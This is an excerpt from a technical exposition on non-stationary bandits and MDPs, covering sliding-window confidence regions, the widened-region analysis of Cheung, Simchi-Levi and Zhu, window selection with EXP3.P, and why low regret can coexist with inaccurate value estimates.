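Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, simplified the analysis of exponential weights. In linear bandits, their method needs only one matrix, and its bound depends less on the number of features. Under gradual drift, the bound still grows as T^(3/4). Because this is an upper bound, the gap to T^(2/3) may come from the proofs rather than from weighting itself. They also note that MASTER's guarantee for linear bandits requires the same set of actions at every step.

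### How a window can mislead a planner

Optimism normally relies on a confidence region, a set of models that fit the data closely enough. In a fixed environment, the region very probably contains the true model, so the most favourable model in it predicts at least as much reward as the true one. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, found that this reasoning can fail when the region comes from a window of drifting data.

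One example has two states with two actions each. In each state, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the other state. From time to time, the two actions swap roles. The agent could always change states in a single step, but almost every time it happens to pick the action that currently keeps it in place.

When a 4,000-step window contains three swaps, each action leaves the state unchanged in at least 1,000 of 1,001 tries. The model estimated from these data is a mixture of two environments that resembles neither, and in it, changing states takes about 1,000 steps.

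Ordinary confidence intervals do not solve the problem. Even under the most favourable model in the confidence region, the number of steps needed to reach the reward still grows roughly as the square root of the window length, so a planner might give up on a reward that is actually one step away. The example shows that the usual proof of low regret fails, though it doesn't show that regret must be high.

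Cheung and colleagues widen the region by a fixed margin, so a model may differ from the average transition probabilities by the usual allowance for noise plus that margin. In the example, a margin of 0.1 lets the planner shift another 5% of probability from staying to moving, so it predicts a change of state within about 20 steps.

The proof considers two cases. If the current environment lies inside the widened region, the optimistic model's estimated reward is at least as high as the true reward. Otherwise, the environment must have changed by more than the margin within the window. Such changes use up part of the variation budget, so they can't happen too often. A larger margin makes the second case rarer but lets the model overestimate reward by more. With the best window and margin, the regret is of order B^(1/4)T^(3/4), ignoring factors that depend on the size of the environment.

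*Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019), a longer version of the same work, shows that the regions don't need widening if, for every pair of states, there is one action that has at least a fixed chance of leading directly from the first to the second throughout the run. A shop managing its stock of one product meets this requirement under a mild condition on demand, but the two-state example does not, because no single action always moves between the states.

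### Choosing a window by the rewards it earns

The best window and margin depend on the variation budget, which the agent seldom knows. Cheung and colleagues therefore treat each pair of settings as an option in a bandit problem. They divide the run into blocks and use the EXP3.P algorithm to pick a pair for each block. The agent restarts with those settings, and the algorithm scores them by the total reward the agent earns during the block.

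EXP3.P is more likely to pick settings with high estimated scores, but it gives every setting at least a small chance. It divides each score by the probability of picking the settings that produced it, so that rarely used settings are not at a disadvantage. It also accounts for how the agent's earlier choices affect the state at the start of a block.

Touati and Vincent use the same approach to choose μ. For a million episodes, they need only 1,000 blocks of 1,000 episodes and ten candidates, each with half the memory of the one before. Learning which candidate is best adds regret of order K^(3/4), so the overall rate stays the same for budgets of at least 1. But when the environment changes very little, this added regret dominates, and Wei and Luo call the approach suboptimal.

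A block provides scores only for the settings that the agent used, because the agent can't know what it would have earned with the others. Observations in Khodadadian's method for combining trackers don't have this limit. The scores measure reward rather than accuracy, so the settings with the highest scores may not give the most accurate values.

### Why low regret does not require accurate values

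Optimistic methods achieve low regret with values that are deliberately too high. When Zhou and colleagues' agent is given the amount of environment change between restarts, its action values are, with high probability, at least as high as the optimal values for every state and action. These overestimates can remain large for actions the agent rarely tries. Errors in states the agent never reaches also don't affect regret.

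The consequences of a bad choice can also fade. Musavi and Ornik study an agent that can observe its state and update its plan only occasionally. Between updates, it acts on the last state it saw. Their bound on the resulting regret grows with the time between updates and the speed of drift. But the bound shrinks if the agent soon tends to reach the same states as an optimal agent, because an early mistake then has less effect later.

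An agent can also have high regret when its values for the current policy are accurate, as the agent that never retried option B did. A small average error guarantees little about the quality of decisions. Khodadadian's bound weights squared errors by how often the policy visits each state, but the greedy-policy bound depends on the largest error in any state. The weighted mean squared error can be 0.04 when the error is 2 in a state that receives 1% of the visits. With γ = 0.9, the greedy-policy bound then allows a loss of 36.
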